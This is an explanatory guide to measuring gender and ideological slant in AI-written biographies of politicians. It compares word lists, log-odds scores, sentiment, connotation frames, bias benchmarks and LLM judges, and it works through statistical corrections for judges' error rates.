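The missing descriptions also limit what the evaluator can conclude about framing. In the example, if all 30 missing descriptions of women had mentioned decisiveness and none of the 5 missing descriptions of men had, the rates would have been 58 per cent for women and 38 per cent for men. If none of the women's and all of the men's had mentioned it, the rates would have been 28 and 43 per cent. So the 40 per cent found in both groups is compatible with a gap of 20 points in women's favour or 15 points in men's.

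## Scoring words and sentences

The evaluator has to score several hundred descriptions in order to compare them. The simplest method counts words from a fixed list. Other methods search the whole vocabulary for words that distinguish the groups, or score how each sentence presents the person. The methods often give different results for the same text because each leaves out something that another measures.

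### Counting words from a list

A lexicon is a fixed list of words in a category, such as the effort, ability and standout words from research on recommendation letters. The usual score is a rate:

rate = 1,000 × listed words / all words in the text

A 300-word biography has more chances to include "decisive" than a 100-word one, and dividing the number of listed words by the text's length corrects for that. Rates for short texts are still unreliable, because one listed word in a 50-word description gives a rate of 20 per 1,000, and the model's next attempt may give 0. It is therefore best to combine all the repeated texts about a politician into one rate, then average the politicians' rates within each group. Treating all the women's texts as one long document would give extra weight to the women with the longest biographies.

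A word counter ignores the rest of the sentence, which leads to four common errors.

| Error | Sentence | What the counter records |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Colleagues found him anything but decisive." | An agentic word for him |
| Quotation | "Her own campaign called her 'brilliant'." | An ability word in the model's own voice |
| Someone else | "She relied on a brilliant deputy." | An ability word for her |
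| Job words | "She was minister for social care." | A communal word for her |

A rule that checks for "not" before a listed word reduces the first error. It catches "not decisive" but misses "anything but decisive".

The evaluator has to decide how to score quotations. When a model quotes someone who called a person brilliant, the praise is not in the model's own words, but quoting praise mainly for one group would itself be slant. The evaluator can count words inside and outside quotation marks separately.

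To tell whom a word describes, a program has to analyse the grammar and work out whom pronouns such as "she" refer to. Older tools often failed at this. In *Contextual Affective Analysis*, Field, Bhat and Tsvetkov (2019) studied news about the #MeToo movement. They found 28 people and other entities that were mentioned at least three times in ten articles, but their software found only four of them. Biographies are easier because most of the text is about one person.

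Counting job words is the most serious error because it can create a gap where none exists. Suppose a counter finds 4 communal words per 1,000 in texts about women and 2 in texts about men. The evaluator then checks the hits by hand and finds that half of the women's are names of ministries, compared with a tenth of the men's. The corrected rates are 2.0 and 1.8, so most of the gap disappears. Replacing the names of offices and parties with a neutral placeholder before counting prevents much of this error, but the evaluator should still read a random sample of hits from each group.

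Word lists can also miss relevant words, and correcting false hits does not fix this. The standard lists missed most of the common words in the physics and social science letters.

### Searching the whole vocabulary

An evaluator can find which words appear more often for one group than for the other, instead of choosing words in advance. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) used US Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000 to show that the obvious ways of doing this give misleading results.

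They first subtracted each word's share of Republican speech from its share of Democratic speech. The top Democratic words included "to", "my" and "and", and the top Republican words included "the" and "of". None of these words is partisan, but they are so common that small chance variations in their use produce large differences.

Ratios have the opposite fault. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which reflects how the two parties framed the issue. But the ratio for "April" was 7.4, and words that only one party used had infinite ratios, so rare words dominated the list.

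Researchers often patch these problems by deleting function words or setting a minimum count. Monroe and colleagues object that deleting function words would remove "her", which matters in a debate about abortion, but keep "Senate", which looked Democratic only because it was frequent. In a comparison of men's and women's biographies, though, "her" is uninformative. A minimum count removes the most extreme cases, but the words just above the cut-off then become the most extreme.

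#### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often a word and a group occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, group) = ln [ p(word, group) / (p(word) × p(group)) ]

Here p is a probability and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a model writes 50,000 words about men and 50,000 about women, and "decisive" occurs 30 times for the men and 15 times for the women. If gender made no difference, we would expect 22.5 occurrences in each group. The PMI is ln(30 / 22.5) = 0.29 for men and ln(15 / 22.5) = −0.41 for women, where zero means no association.

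PMI does not reflect the amount of evidence. A word that occurs only once in the 100,000 words, in a text about a man, has a PMI of ln(1 / 0.5) = 0.69 for men and would rank well above "decisive".

One safeguard is to require an association to be both large and statistically significant. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) did this for invented characters in stories by 23 models. It kept a pair of attributes, such as low income and basic education, only if the pair occurred at least twice as often as expected and passed a significance test. That threshold would be too strict for comparing two equally large groups, though. A word that appeared only in texts about men would occur exactly twice as often as expected, so even "decisive", at 29 to 1, would fail.

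#### Log-odds with a prior

Monroe and colleagues recommend a score that accounts for how much evidence there is for each word. The score uses a prior, which works like adding a small amount of text to both groups, with each word at its normal frequency. A rare word then needs more than one or two chance occurrences to stand out. The score also divides the difference between the groups by the uncertainty in that difference.

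For a given word, let y be its count in a group's texts and n the total number of words in them. Let a be the word's count in the prior and A the total size of the prior. The difference in log-odds between men (m) and women (w) is

δ = ln [ (y_m + a) / (n_m + A − y_m − a) ] − ln [ (y_w + a) / (n_w + A − y_w − a) ]

Its variance is approximately

variance = 1 / (y_m + a) + 1 / (y_w + a)

and the final score is

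z = δ / √variance

For "decisive", take a prior count of 10 in 10,000 words:

δ = ln(40 / 59,960) − ln(25 / 59,975) = 0.47

variance = 1/40 + 1/25 = 0.065

z = 0.47 / √0.065 = 1.84

A common cut-off is 1.96, which chance alone would exceed in either direction about 5 per cent of the time. So even though the model used "decisive" twice as often for men, the result is inconclusive. With ten times as much text and the same rates, z would be about 6.8.

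The choice of prior matters when a result is this close to the cut-off.

| Prior count of "decisive" | Log-odds difference | z |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0.69 | 2.19 |
| 4.5 in 10,000 words | 0.57 | 2.01 |
| 10 in 10,000 words | 0.47 | 1.84 |

The middle row uses the actual frequency of "decisive" in the model's texts. The last row uses about twice that frequency as the word's normal rate, which pulls the two groups closer together. An evaluator who tried several priors could pick the one that gave the result they wanted, so they should fix the prior before seeing the results. Word frequencies from a large collection of similar biographies would be a reasonable basis for it.

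In the Senate speeches, a prior based on other topics improved the list. Among the top Republican words, forms of "alive", "infant", "brutal", "brain" and "necessary" replaced "the", "you", "not", "of" and "be". A comparison of male and female Democrats showed that they differed in whether they called the person having the abortion a "woman" or a "mother", a difference few researchers would have put on a list in advance.

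The researchers also checked that their methods would not find a party lean where there was none. They applied a stricter version, which sets unclear differences to exactly zero, to speeches congratulating sports teams. It found only a few words with a slight party lean.

The z score is less reliable when a model writes repeatedly about the same people, because the formula treats every word as separate evidence. For example, 20 of the 30 uses of "decisive" might come from 20 biographies of one minister. The search is therefore better for suggesting words to test than for proving that a gap exists.

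### Words that older models linked to politicians

*Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* reports the largest search of this kind for politicians, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It examined models from before ChatGPT, with 11 million to 570 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These models filled in a blank next to each politician's name, in up to seven languages, rather than writing whole texts.

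The researchers avoided full sentences such as "Obama is ___" because the wording can influence the answer. In Spanish, for example, one of the two verbs for "to be" suggests a temporary state, and "Obama está bueno" would mean that he is good-looking. They also reduced each word to its dictionary form. Otherwise French "beau" and "belle", which both mean "beautiful", would have counted as a difference between men and women.

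They then used PMI and a more elaborate model that sorts words by gender and sentiment. Words about appearance and marital status, such as "beautiful" and "divorced", were mostly associated with women. Positive English adjectives for men often described character, such as "bold" and "independent". Larger language models were not significantly more biased than smaller ones.

Sentiment depended heavily on the language. In English, the models associated more negative words with men than with women, but the study's final version reports the opposite for most of the other languages, so an evaluation in English alone would have been misleading.

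The researchers suspected that the English result came from strongly positive words such as "beloved" and "marry", so it does not mean that the models respected women more. *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit* (Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein, 2022) likewise looked for "benevolent sexism" in seemingly positive comments about female politicians. A high sentiment score can reflect stereotypes about women as well as admiration for a politician's work.

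The sorting by sentiment was also unreliable for some words. In Spanish, the ten most typical positive words for women included "acusado" (accused), and those for men included "enterrado" (buried). Such errors make small differences between languages hard to trust. Putting a word next to a bare name is also very different from writing a biography, in which the model chooses facts as well as adjectives.

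### Sentiment and regard

Sentiment analysis labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. It comes closest to measuring tone, but only if it scores the tone towards the right person. "The minister exposed a cruel and corrupt scheme" uses negative words but makes the minister look good.

Hoxha and Qirici's *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) shows how easily a score can measure an article's overall tone instead of its tone toward a person. They had a language model read 8,358 Albanian news articles, give each a single sentiment label and list the people in it. They scored a news source's treatment of a person by taking the share of its articles mentioning that person that were positive and subtracting the share that were negative. By this measure, reports of a politician visiting earthquake victims would count as negative treatment of the politician. The score can help find articles worth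 reading, but it doesn't measure how they portray anyone.

Asking for the sentiment towards a named politician solves that problem, but the score can then depend on the name. Hoxha and Qirici cite a finding by Elbouanani and colleagues that models label the tone of identical phrases differently when the politician's name changes. A scorer with this bias could find slant in neutral descriptions or miss it in slanted ones. Replacing real names with invented ones reduced the effect. To compare descriptions of men and women, the evaluator should also make the pronouns the same in every text before scoring it.

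Regard is a related measure that Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2019. It asks whether a text would lead readers to think more or less highly of the person. The two can point in opposite directions:

| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard |
|---|---|---|
| "She smiled happily as she made coffee for the ministers." | Positive | Low or neutral |
| "He died in prison after defending free elections." | Negative | High |

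Regard is closer to what matters in a biography. But Sheng and colleagues developed it for short sentences about groups of people, which might describe someone as having a respected job or committing a crime. Nearly every sentence about a finance minister implies high status, so a regard classifier would probably label both "decisive" and "hard-working" positive and miss the contrast between them.

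### Agentic and communal sentences

A classifier is a program that learns to assign labels from examples that people have labelled. An agentic-communal classifier labels whole sentences as agentic or communal, and a biography's score is the share of its sentences labelled agentic, as in the study of students' career plans.

A classifier can catch what a word list misses. For example, "She took charge of the talks" contains no trait word but is clearly agentic. It can also learn that "not decisive" and "decisive" mean different things.

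A program that must label each sentence either agentic or communal works poorly on sentences that fit both labels or neither. "She won over the unions and forced the reform through parliament" is both, and "He was born in Lyon" is neither. If biographies of women contain more sentences about family background, these forced choices could produce a gap between women's and men's scores. Separate yes-or-no labels for agentic and communal content avoid this problem.

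Like word lists, classifiers can confuse a job with a trait. One that has learned to associate hospitals with caring may label a sentence about a health minister's budget cuts as communal. Before using a classifier, the evaluator should compare its labels with human labels on sentences about politicians, separately for men and women.

### Power and agency in verbs

Connotation frames score what verbs imply about the people involved, such as the difference between "cut" and "helped bring down" in the finance ministers' descriptions. They usually cover three dimensions:

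- **Power:** does the verb suggest that the subject has more power than the object, or less?
- **Agency:** does the subject seem active and in control?
- **Sentiment:** does the writer seem to view the subject, or the object, favourably?

Each answer is scored +1, 0 or −1. In "The firefighter rescued the boy", an example from Park and colleagues, the firefighter gets +1 for both power and agency, and the boy gets −1 for power. Power and agency can differ. In "She amuses him", annotators gave her high agency but gave him more power.

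A politician's score is the average over all the verbs attached to them. Suppose a minister is the subject of three verbs with power scores of +1, +1 and 0, and the object of one verb with a power score of +1, which counts as −1 for its object. The minister's power score is (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0.25.

Separate scores are useful because sympathy and power often differ. In 27,602 articles about #MeToo, Field and colleagues found that journalists generally portrayed women who reported harassment sympathetically but gave them little power. They also compared two accusers, Leeann Tweeden and the actress Rose McGowan. Articles about Tweeden mostly described what a senator had done to her, while those about McGowan focused on what she said afterwards. McGowan scored higher on both sentiment and power, so a single tone score would have missed part of the difference.

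#### How reliable the verb scores are

The same verb can imply different things in different sentences. "Deserves" is favourable to its subject when a hero deserves praise, but not when a boy deserves punishment. When the #MeToo researchers ignored these contexts, Krippendorff's alpha for annotators' agreement on sentiment was only 0.20 for objects and 0.28 for subjects. Treating each sentence separately raised it to 0.34 and 0.40, still far below the usual minimum of 0.67.

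Park and colleagues measured how often context changes a verb's score in English, Spanish and Russian. For power and agency, a verb's score in a particular sentence differed from its average score between 25 and 35 per cent of the time. Agreement between their annotators was low, although in most disagreements one annotator chose a neutral label and another chose a positive or negative one.

Existing lists also leave out many verbs. They covered fewer than 30 per cent of the different verbs in the #MeToo articles, so the researchers trained a program to predict scores for the rest from the surrounding words. They tested whether it could identify which of two people or organisations the articles portrayed as more powerful. The program agreed with human annotators on 71 per cent of 49 pairs, compared with 57 per cent for the original lists. The test was small and used coverage of only one scandal.

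#### Verbs in other languages

Connotations do not translate well. In 1952, a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing over a homosexual relationship, and he underwent hormone injections. Park and colleagues found that the English Wikipedia used the verb "accepted" for his decision to take them, while the Spanish edition used "chose" and the Russian edition used "preferred". The Spanish and Russian verbs make an act under duress sound like a free decision.

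When the researchers translated verbs and reused the English scores, those scores differed from native speakers' scores about half the time for agency. For power, they differed 38 per cent of the time in Russian and 51 per cent in Spanish. Translating whole sentences before scoring them also worked worse than training a program on annotations in the original language. An evaluator who compares politicians across regions therefore needs annotators for each language, or should compare only texts in one language.

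#### Reputation and real events

A score is supposed to measure the text, but the scoring program may already associate a famous name with power. In *Entity-Centric Contextual Affective Analysis*, Field and Tsvetkov (2019) tested this by scoring people from embeddings instead of the verb lists. Embeddings are the numbers that a language model uses to represent a word in its context.

The method did well at predicting how powerful ordinary words sound, and one version's ranking of the world's most powerful people partly matched that of *Forbes* magazine. But on the 49 pairs from the #MeToo articles, it was right only 37 to 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. This is probably because film producers such as Harvey Weinstein were powerful in the texts the models had learned from, whereas these articles described their fall. Hiding the person's name from the model raised accuracy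 to 53 to 55 per cent.

Even an accurate score can reflect events rather than framing. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) applied connotation frames to articles on 158 wars in 20 language editions of Wikipedia. It measured how much more power each edition gave its own side than the enemy. Across editions, this gap correlated at 0.95 with how often that side had won its battles. Winners "capture" and "defeat", so the verbs describing them convey more power whoever writes the article.

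Some differences between editions remained after the researchers accounted for who won each battle. Japanese, Hebrew and Russian articles portrayed their own side as more powerful than English articles did, while Arabic and Vietnamese articles portrayed theirs as less powerful. Victory is a crude control, though, and the researchers translated every article into English before scoring it. A second translation program produced comparable results, but both programs could have lost the same connotations.

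Political biographies have the same problem. A minister who won five elections will be the subject of stronger verbs than one who lost two, so power scores need matched pairs or a reference text. Some verbs also sound stronger than the actions they describe. In the Arabic, Vietnamese and Ukrainian articles, "condemn" was common in sentences where a country's own side scored high, so a politician who mostly condemns things could appear more powerful than one who passes laws.

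### The same two sentences, scored by each method

The pension reform sentences about the two finance ministers show how far the methods can diverge:

> He pushed a pension reform through parliament over union protests.

> After long talks with the unions, parliament passed her pension reform.

The table gives the most likely result for each method.

| Method | His sentence | Her sentence | Apparent conclusion |
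|---|---|---|---|
| Trait-word list | No listed words | No listed words | No gap |
| Sentiment of the whole sentence | Slightly negative, because of "protests" | Neutral | Favours her |
| Regard | Positive | Positive or neutral | Little or no gap |
| Agentic-communal classifier | Agentic | Communal, because of the talks | He leads, she gets along |
| Connotation frames | Power +1, agency +1 | No score | Nothing to compare |

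The politician in the last row has no score because she is neither the subject nor the object of "passed". Connotation frames assign the power to parliament instead. An average over her other verbs would ignore this sentence, even though losing credit for her own reform is part of the slant. The evaluator should therefore also report how often each politician is the subject of the sentence about their own achievement.

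None of these methods detects that his sentence leaves out the talks and hers leaves out the protests. Detecting omissions requires the list of facts described earlier. A practical approach combines a few trait-word categories, a score for who gets credit for each result and a count of omitted facts, with the vocabulary search as a check for anything unexpected. Sentiment is also worth reporting, but a gap of zero is not evidence that the descriptions are equal.

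### What existing bias benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a standard test with fixed prompts and a fixed scoring method. Developers sometimes use benchmarks to show that a model treats groups fairly. Three well-known ones are relevant here: BOLD (Dhamala et al., 2021), HolisticBias (Smith et al., 2022), and Marked Personas (Cheng et al., 2023).

| Benchmark | Input | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
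| BOLD | The opening words of Wikipedia sentences, grouped by profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology | Sentiment, toxicity, regard and similar features of the model's continuation |
| HolisticBias | Template sentences containing hundreds of descriptions of people, such as a disability or nationality | Whether the model finds some descriptions less likely, or responds to them in a different style |
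| Marked Personas | A request to describe an imaginary person of a given race and gender | Words that distinguish descriptions of one group from those of another |

A model could do well on all three and still write slanted biographies of politicians. BOLD comes closest to using real politicians' biographies, because its gender prompts come from Wikipedia pages about actors and actresses. But it does not pair people with similar careers or check the text against their records.

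HolisticBias covers far more groups, but it measures a model's responses to generic phrases such as "a deaf person". Like a test with invented ministers, it cannot detect slant in what the model has learned about a real politician.

Marked Personas is the closest in method because it uses the log-odds score from *Fightin' Words* to find distinguishing words, many of which are compliments. However, the people it studies are imaginary, so they have no record to check those words against. A model that keeps calling imaginary women "resilient" is stereotyping, but the same word may be accurate for a real minister who rebuilt her career after losing two elections.

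Many older tests have also become too easy. Le Jeune and colleagues report that recent models score so close to the maximum on the well-known ones that the scores no longer separate the models. Most of those tests ask a model to recognise a stereotype or complete a template.

To study longer writing, the researchers collected about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as a low income, and the model made up the rest. A panel of 247 people in Britain rated whether the resulting associations reinforced harmful stereotypes. Even the least biased of the 23 models produced between 20 and 30 harmful associations, and every model produced some that it had itself rated as harmful.

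However, the stories were about invented people, so this newer test also cannot show how a model describes real politicians. Its results could even overstate the problem for them, since a model writing a biography has known facts to follow and less to make up.

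## Using language models as judges and checking them

An LLM judge is a large language model that answers questions about a text, much as a human coder does with a codebook. It can recognise that "anything but decisive" is a criticism, or that "parliament passed her pension reform" takes credit away from the minister. Simpler methods tend to miss both. An LLM judge is also cheap to run. For *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) collected 10,944 ratings from three current models for about 36 dollars. But a judge is trained on much the same kind of text as the model it evaluates, so it may have picked up the same stereotypes. The evaluator has to find out how often the judge is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often about one group than another.

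### Setting up the judge

1. Write a rubric with one question for each category of framing.
2. Hide names, pronouns and other signs of the group wherever the question allows it.
3. Send each text in a new conversation, mixing the groups in random order.
4. Use judges from several developers and report each one's results separately.
5. Have human coders label a random sample of texts from each group without seeing the judges' answers.
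6. Calculate each judge's error rates for each group and correct the results.

For the two finance ministers, the rubric might include these questions:

| Category | Question for the judge |
|---|---|
| Ability | Does the text state or imply that the minister is knowledgeable or talented? |
| Effort | Does it state or imply that the minister works hard? |
| Credit | Does it present the minister as the main cause of the lower deficit? |
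| Doubt raisers | Does any phrase weaken praise without reporting a relevant fact? |
| Family | Does it mention a partner or children? |

The judge should answer yes or no and quote the words behind each answer, so that a person can check them. "Is this text biased?" is a poor question because it leaves the definition of bias to the judge. Judges can apply even a more specific term differently. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 and Claude both graded pairs of political answers using the same definition of even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was much more persuasive than the other, while Claude failed it. Separate questions about evidence, clarity and depth would have shown where the two graders differed.

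Judging one text at a time is safest because a judge that sees two texts together may favour whichever comes first. If a question requires a comparison, the evaluator can show each pair in both orders.

### Hiding who the text is about

A party label can change how a judge reads a sentence. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave four models 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos, with different party names attached. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might be attributed to the Greens in one version and to the far-right Freedom Party in another. Ten human coders had judged the same statements in an earlier experiment. The Green label made the humans 22 percentage points more likely to code a statement as positive, and the models about 46 points more likely. Only the labels of the two parties at the extremes affected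 the humans, whereas the centre-left and centre-right labels also affected the models.

Those models are now old, but current ones still react to names. Popov asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to mark four documents out of 10 for writing quality. He changed only the filename, for example to "Document_from_Sergey" or "Document_from_Chen". Gemini marked the "Chen" versions just 0.05 points lower on average, but 0.24 points higher on an exam answer and 0.35 points lower on a book extract. An evaluator who tests a judge for name bias should therefore look at individual texts as well as the average. Popov's names belonged to supposed authors rather than the people described, so the effect on biographies could be larger or smaller.

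Pronouns need hiding too. *BiasScope* (2026), which looks for biases in LLM judges, includes both name bias and pronoun bias in its starting list. A masked version of the woman minister's description would begin:

> Hard-working and popular with colleagues, PERSON took office as rising exports were lifting tax revenue.

The evaluator should replace "husband" and "wife" with "spouse", make gendered titles neutral, and also remove names from filenames and web addresses. Using "they" for everyone is risky. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) cites 2023 research in which language models handled gender-neutral pronouns less well than "he" and "she". One alternative is to make two copies of every text, one with "he" and one with "she", and average the judge's answers. Any consistent difference between the answers for the two copies comes from the judge, so this method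 also measures the judge's bias.

Masking doesn't always hide a person's sex. A judge can recognise Angela Merkel from "led Germany for 16 years" whatever the pronoun. Masking is also unsuitable when the question is whether the text mentions the person's sex, because the judge needs the original wording to answer. To test the masking, the evaluator can ask the judge to guess each person's sex. If the judge is right far more than half the time, signs of gender remain, or the judge is guessing from stereotypes.

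### Four judges on Wikipedia and Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, generates with its model Grok. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) used LLM judges to compare how the two encyclopedias portray politicians. They started with 9,752 people who had served in a government between 2016 and 2023. Experts had scored the parties of 6,846 of them on ideology, but most of these politicians lacked an article in one or both encyclopedias. After also dropping short articles and doubtful matches, they were left with 1,394 politicians from 145 countries.

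Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5 each rated every article once, on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The prompt defined neutrality in terms close to Wikipedia's policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia, so the researchers removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles. About 86 per cent of the ratings stayed the same, and only about 4 per cent switched between favourable and unfavourable.

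The judges differed enormously in strictness. The average ratings in the last two columns follow from the study's regression results.

| Judge | Rated neutral, all articles | Rated neutral, Grokipedia | Rated neutral, Wikipedia | Average rating, Grokipedia | Average rating, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 25.0% | 15.2% | 34.7% | +0.55 | +0.27 |
| Grok | 67.8% | 65.6% | 70.0% | +0.12 | −0.04 |
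| Mistral | 82.9% | 79.2% | 86.7% | +0.08 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek | 86.9% | 84.1% | 89.7% | +0.03 | −0.05 |

To see whether ideology mattered, Vlahos and colleagues subtracted each politician's Grokipedia rating from their Wikipedia rating and fitted a regression:

Wikipedia rating − Grokipedia rating = α + β₁x₁ + … + β₉x₉ + error

Each x is the party's score on one of nine dimensions, such as economic policy or openness to immigration. Each β is the change in the rating gap when that score rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The researchers also ran a regression for each encyclopedia separately. The main results were:

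| Party's position | Wikipedia minus Grokipedia | Grokipedia alone | Wikipedia alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economically right-wing | −0.226 | +0.221 | No significant effect |
| Supports LGBT equality | +0.172 | −0.095 | +0.077 |
| Committed to democratic pluralism | −0.081 | +0.119 | No significant effect |
| Supports women's equality at work | +0.055 | −0.050 | No significant effect |
| Open to immigration | No significant effect | No significant effect | +0.036 |

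Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia was more favourable to those from socially liberal parties. The effects are modest. A coefficient of 0.22 is equivalent to about one rating in five moving up by a single point.

The regressions explained 22 per cent of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6 per cent of the variation in Wikipedia's. Vlahos and colleagues take this as evidence that ideology matters more on Grokipedia. That is probably right, but the percentages also include variation that arises because some judges were stricter than others. By a rough calculation from the published figures, strictness accounts for about a third of the Grokipedia percentage and three quarters of the Wikipedia one. Ideology therefore explains very little of how the judges rated Wikipedia.

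### What survives when judges disagree

Comparisons are more reliable than absolute rates. All four judges rated Wikipedia neutral more often than Grokipedia, and all four rated Grokipedia more favourable to politicians on average. A strict judge marks both encyclopedias harshly, so its strictness largely cancels out in the comparison.

The reported share of biased articles is unreliable because it depends heavily on which model is the judge. Vlahos and colleagues report that 39 per cent of Grokipedia ratings indicated bias, but this is an average over four judges that differed widely. The figure would have been 85 per cent with Claude alone and 16 per cent with DeepSeek alone. The gap between the encyclopedias is also uncertain, ranging from 4 percentage points with Grok as judge to 20 with Claude.

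The study's conclusion that both encyclopedias portray politicians favourably overall also does not hold across judges. For Wikipedia, it depends entirely on Claude, as the other three judges gave it average ratings slightly below zero. It is less clear whether the ideology results hold for each judge, because the regressions pool the judges. Repeating the regressions for each judge would settle the question.

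Krippendorff's alpha for the four judges was 0.40, far below the usual minimum of 0.67. All four gave the same rating to only 24 per cent of articles, although large disagreements were uncommon. Low agreement is less damaging if it comes from differences in strictness than if the judges disagree about which articles are more favourable. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by comparing the judges' rankings of the articles.

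Even if the judges agreed fully, they could all share a bias. The prompt named the politician, so a judge's opinion of that person could have affected the rating. Any such effect should mostly cancel out when the evaluator subtracts one encyclopedia's rating from the other's, because both articles are about the same person. It would remain in each encyclopedia's separate results.

Grok rated its own encyclopedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, which is evidence against simple favouritism. But its ratings also showed the smallest difference in how often the two were neutral. Popov likewise found that models did not consistently favour documents that carried their own name, though they did show some preference for text they had actually written. It is sensible to leave the model under test off the panel, or at least to report the results without it.

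Vlahos and colleagues did not compare the judges with human coders, as they acknowledge. Their single scale also measures tone rather than framing.

### How a judge can create a gap

A judge's strictness cancels out of a comparison between two groups only if it is the same for both. Suppose that 10 per cent of descriptions contain a doubt raiser, for women and men alike. The judge finds 80 per cent of these in both groups, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the women's clean descriptions and 2 per cent of the men's. This could happen if the judge reads "she proved a capable minister" as a sign of surprise but the same sentence about a man as plain praise.

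| Per 1,000 descriptions | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Contain a doubt raiser | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 45 | 18 |
| Total flagged | 125 | 98 |

The judge's figures are 12.5 per cent for women and 9.8 per cent for men, a false gap of 2.7 points. Collecting more descriptions would only make the gap look more certain.

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply their solution, published by Rogan and Gladen in 1978, to LLM judges:

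true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the judge finds. The false positive rate is the share of clean texts that it wrongly flags. For the two groups:

women: (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 0.10

men: (0.098 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.078 / 0.78 = 0.10

The correction works only with separate error rates for women and men. If the evaluator pooled the human labels, they would apply a single false positive rate of 3.5 per cent to everyone. The corrected rates would then be 11.8 per cent for women and 8.2 per cent for men, so the correction would widen the false gap from 2.7 points to 3.5.

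Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting a judge's scores with shared error rates can make a comparison less accurate. LLM judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the other, but one of the judges scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between groups of people.

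The size of the distortion depends on the formula's denominator, sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that guesses at random has a J of 0. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error. In Fiedler's biology example, the judge's J was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. He recommends reporting J for each side of a comparison and the difference between the two, with a margin of error for both. If the difference is clearly not zero, using shared error rates can't be justified. A small difference doesn't guarantee that shared rates are safe. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, they still produced a false gap.

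### How many texts people need to label

The evaluator estimates the judge's error rates from human labels, so those labels limit how precise the correction can be. Suppose human coders label 200 descriptions per group and the judge labels those and another 1,000. If 10 per cent of descriptions contain a doubt raiser, the evaluator has only about 20 real cases per group from which to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

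There are three ways to estimate the gap. The evaluator could ignore the judge and compare the human labels directly, or apply the correction formula to the judge's results. The remaining option is to combine the two:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the other texts − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge follows the human coders. Suppose the coders find doubt raisers in 9 per cent of the sample, while the judge's rate is 11 per cent in the same sample and 12.5 per cent in the other texts. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 9 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 9.75 per cent. The version that chooses λ to minimise uncertainty, which Fiedler calls PPI++, was generally the most reliable method he tested, but it still overestimated the gap in biology, where the judge was very poor.

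For the doubt-raiser example, the approximate 95 per cent margins of error on the gap between women and men are:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.9 points |
| Judge with the correction formula | ±6.6 points |
| Human labels and judge combined | ±4.4 points |

With the correction formula, adding the judge's 1,000 extra labels per group gives a slightly worse estimate than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues found a similar result in real data when they tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better. None of the judges was accurate enough for its corrected judgements to beat using the human votes directly. Better judges or easier questions can reverse this result, as they did on another benchmark in the same study.

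The texts that human coders label should be a random sample of the texts under study. If the coders label only texts that the judge flagged, they will never see the cases it missed. The combined method is also biased if the feature is more or less common in the sample than in the remaining texts. The correction formula still works in that case, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both.

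If the human coders share the judge's bias, the correction will not remove the false gap, so the coders should also work from masked texts where possible.

### The FIFO benchmark

*Frame In, Frame Out* (FIFO), Pastorino and Moosavi's study of BBC news summaries, used a jury of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nano to label 15,499 summaries from 27 systems by majority vote. It checked the jury against 320 labels from a linguist, who settled uncertain cases with a second expert. Cohen's kappa between the jury and the experts was 0.61 to 0.62, so the jury was useful but made many errors.

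The experts agreed with 77.8 per cent of the jury's "framed" labels. They also found framing in 16.3 per cent of the summaries that the jury had labelled "not framed". Pastorino and Moosavi used these percentages as weights:

corrected rate = 0.778 × share labelled framed + 0.163 × share labelled not framed

If the jury labels 60 per cent of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is 0.778 × 0.60 + 0.163 × 0.40 = 0.53, or 53 per cent.

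This correction differs from the one for doubt raisers. Its weakness is that the weights depend on how common framing was among the 320 summaries, yet the study applied them to every system and topic. In an invented example, a jury finds 80 per cent of framed summaries and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. If half the expert-labelled summaries are framed, the weights will be 0.89 for flagged summaries and 0.18 for the rest. For a system that frames only 20 per cent of its summaries, the jury will flag 24 per cent, and the weights will give an estimate of 35 per cent. The Rogan–Gladen formula would recover the true 20 per cent.

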